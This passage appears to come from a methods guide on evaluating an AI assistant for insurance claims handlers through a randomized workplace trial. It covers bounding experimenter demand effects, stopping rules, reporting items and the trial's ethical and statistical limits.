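Surveys need a separate check for demand effects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed creating these effects on purpose to see how large they could be. Researchers tell some participants that they expect a higher answer and others that they expect a lower one. If these hints influence participants more than their own guesses about what the researchers want, the answer without demand effects lies between the two results.

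Seven online experiments tested this with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants saw a mild hint that the researchers expected people who read these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The hint had little effect, with an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the "more" and "less" groups. A direct request had a much larger effect. When participants were told "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less, the average gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

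To bound a treatment effect, researchers compare the extremes. Suppose the university asks both groups at the insurer to rate their working day from 0 to 10:

| | Hint to answer lower | No hint | Hint to answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Without the assistant | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

The ordinary estimate is 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0. The lower bound is the lowest rating with the assistant minus the highest without it, 6.8 − 6.1 = 0.7. The upper bound is 7.2 − 5.9 = 1.3. Because even the lower bound is above zero, the insurer could say that handlers prefer working with the assistant even if some of them were being polite.

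The university can run the check with little extra work by repeating a few questions at the end of the survey with a hint added. In the online experiments, this gave much the same bounds as recruiting separate groups. The hint is honest if it refers to "people who see this question", because the university does expect people whose hint says "higher" to give higher answers.

The hint method fails if handlers already have a stronger idea of the desired answer than the hint gives them, which is likely after a year of hearing managers praise AI. The university should then use the strong wording and accept wider bounds. The method also fails if many people do the opposite of what researchers want. Only about 5% did so in the online experiments, but those participants had no jobs at stake, and handlers who fear the assistant may want it to look bad.

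The method should not be used in the daily claims work. An employer's statement that it expects more output is close to an instruction, and de Quidt and colleagues point out that responding to an employer's wishes may be part of what a researcher wants to measure.

### When to stop

The agreement should set the stopping rules in advance and let someone outside the company decide whether to stop the trial. Each week, an independent reviewer could check 100 settled claims from handlers with the assistant and 100 from handlers without it, without knowing which group each claim came from. If the assistant raised the rate of wrong decisions from 4% to 8%, the reviewer would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference after four weeks.

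Checking three times instead of once raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 11%. That is acceptable when checking for harm to customers, because a false alarm only pauses the trial. But the insurer should not accept that risk to end the trial in week 9 because the assistant seems to be improving results, since early estimates that look impressive are often too high.

The trial should also stop at once if a leak shows managers data they promised not to see, as happened with Meta's keystroke programme, because the terms participants agreed to no longer hold. Any breach of the promise about jobs should stop it too. Rising overtime or sick leave in one group should at least trigger a review.

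### What to report

The guidelines on AI trials suggest checking whether researchers can state a result in one sentence with its population, comparison, period and uncertainty. For the insurer's trial, the sentence might read: "Among 360 claims handlers at one insurer who agreed to take part, 12 weeks of access to the assistant raised output by 2.5 claims a day (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5) where team leaders could see individual figures, compared with handlers still waiting for access."

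A report on the trial should also contain:

- The plan that the university registered beforehand, every departure from it, and who paid.
- How many people the university asked, how many agreed to the lottery, to the use of records and to surveys, and how many withdrew, with the past output of each group where they allowed it.
- Who could see which data in which weeks, and which of those observers will remain after the trial.
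- All four group averages, with the interaction and its confidence interval even if the interval includes zero.
- The effect of offering the assistant, followed by how much people used it and any estimate for actual users.
- The version of the assistant and the dates of any updates.
- Wrong decisions, complaints, overtime and signs that handlers were approving drafts unread.
- The promises about jobs and data, and a follow-up after two years on whether the insurer kept them.

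*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers many of the technical items, but the insurer should ignore its advice to log mouse movements, keystrokes and idle time as measures of effort. Such logging might help in a laboratory. In an office it would subject workers to more monitoring, make them less willing to consent to the trial and change the behaviour the insurer wants to measure.

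### What the protocol cannot fix

Handlers in all four groups, including those without a dashboard, know that a university is studying them. If that makes everyone more careful with drafts, the effect is present in every comparison. The university can check whether output changed when it announced the trial, but a storm in the same week could cause the same change. Only a secret trial would remove this error, and the insurer should not study its staff without their knowledge.

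A private website makes it safer to refuse, but some handlers will still sign because they don't want to let colleagues down or don't believe a promise that a new chief executive might reverse. The job guarantee also runs out, and in the third year the insurer can use what it learned to make job cuts that would have been harder to justify before the trial. The handlers who helped will have no special claim to keep their jobs.

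Small firms have a more basic problem, which is that they have too few workers. With 40 handlers, the standard error of the AI effect is 1.9 claims a day before any adjustment, and everyone soon knows who refused. Northeastern University suggests recruiting from several businesses so that the study doesn't fall entirely on one employer's staff. For an AI trial, five insurers with 400 handlers each could supply the 2,000 workers that the interaction requires. The university could publish only the pooled results, so that no employer received figures for its own staff. The companies would have to agree on the same assistant, dashboard and promises about jobs, which competitors may find difficult.
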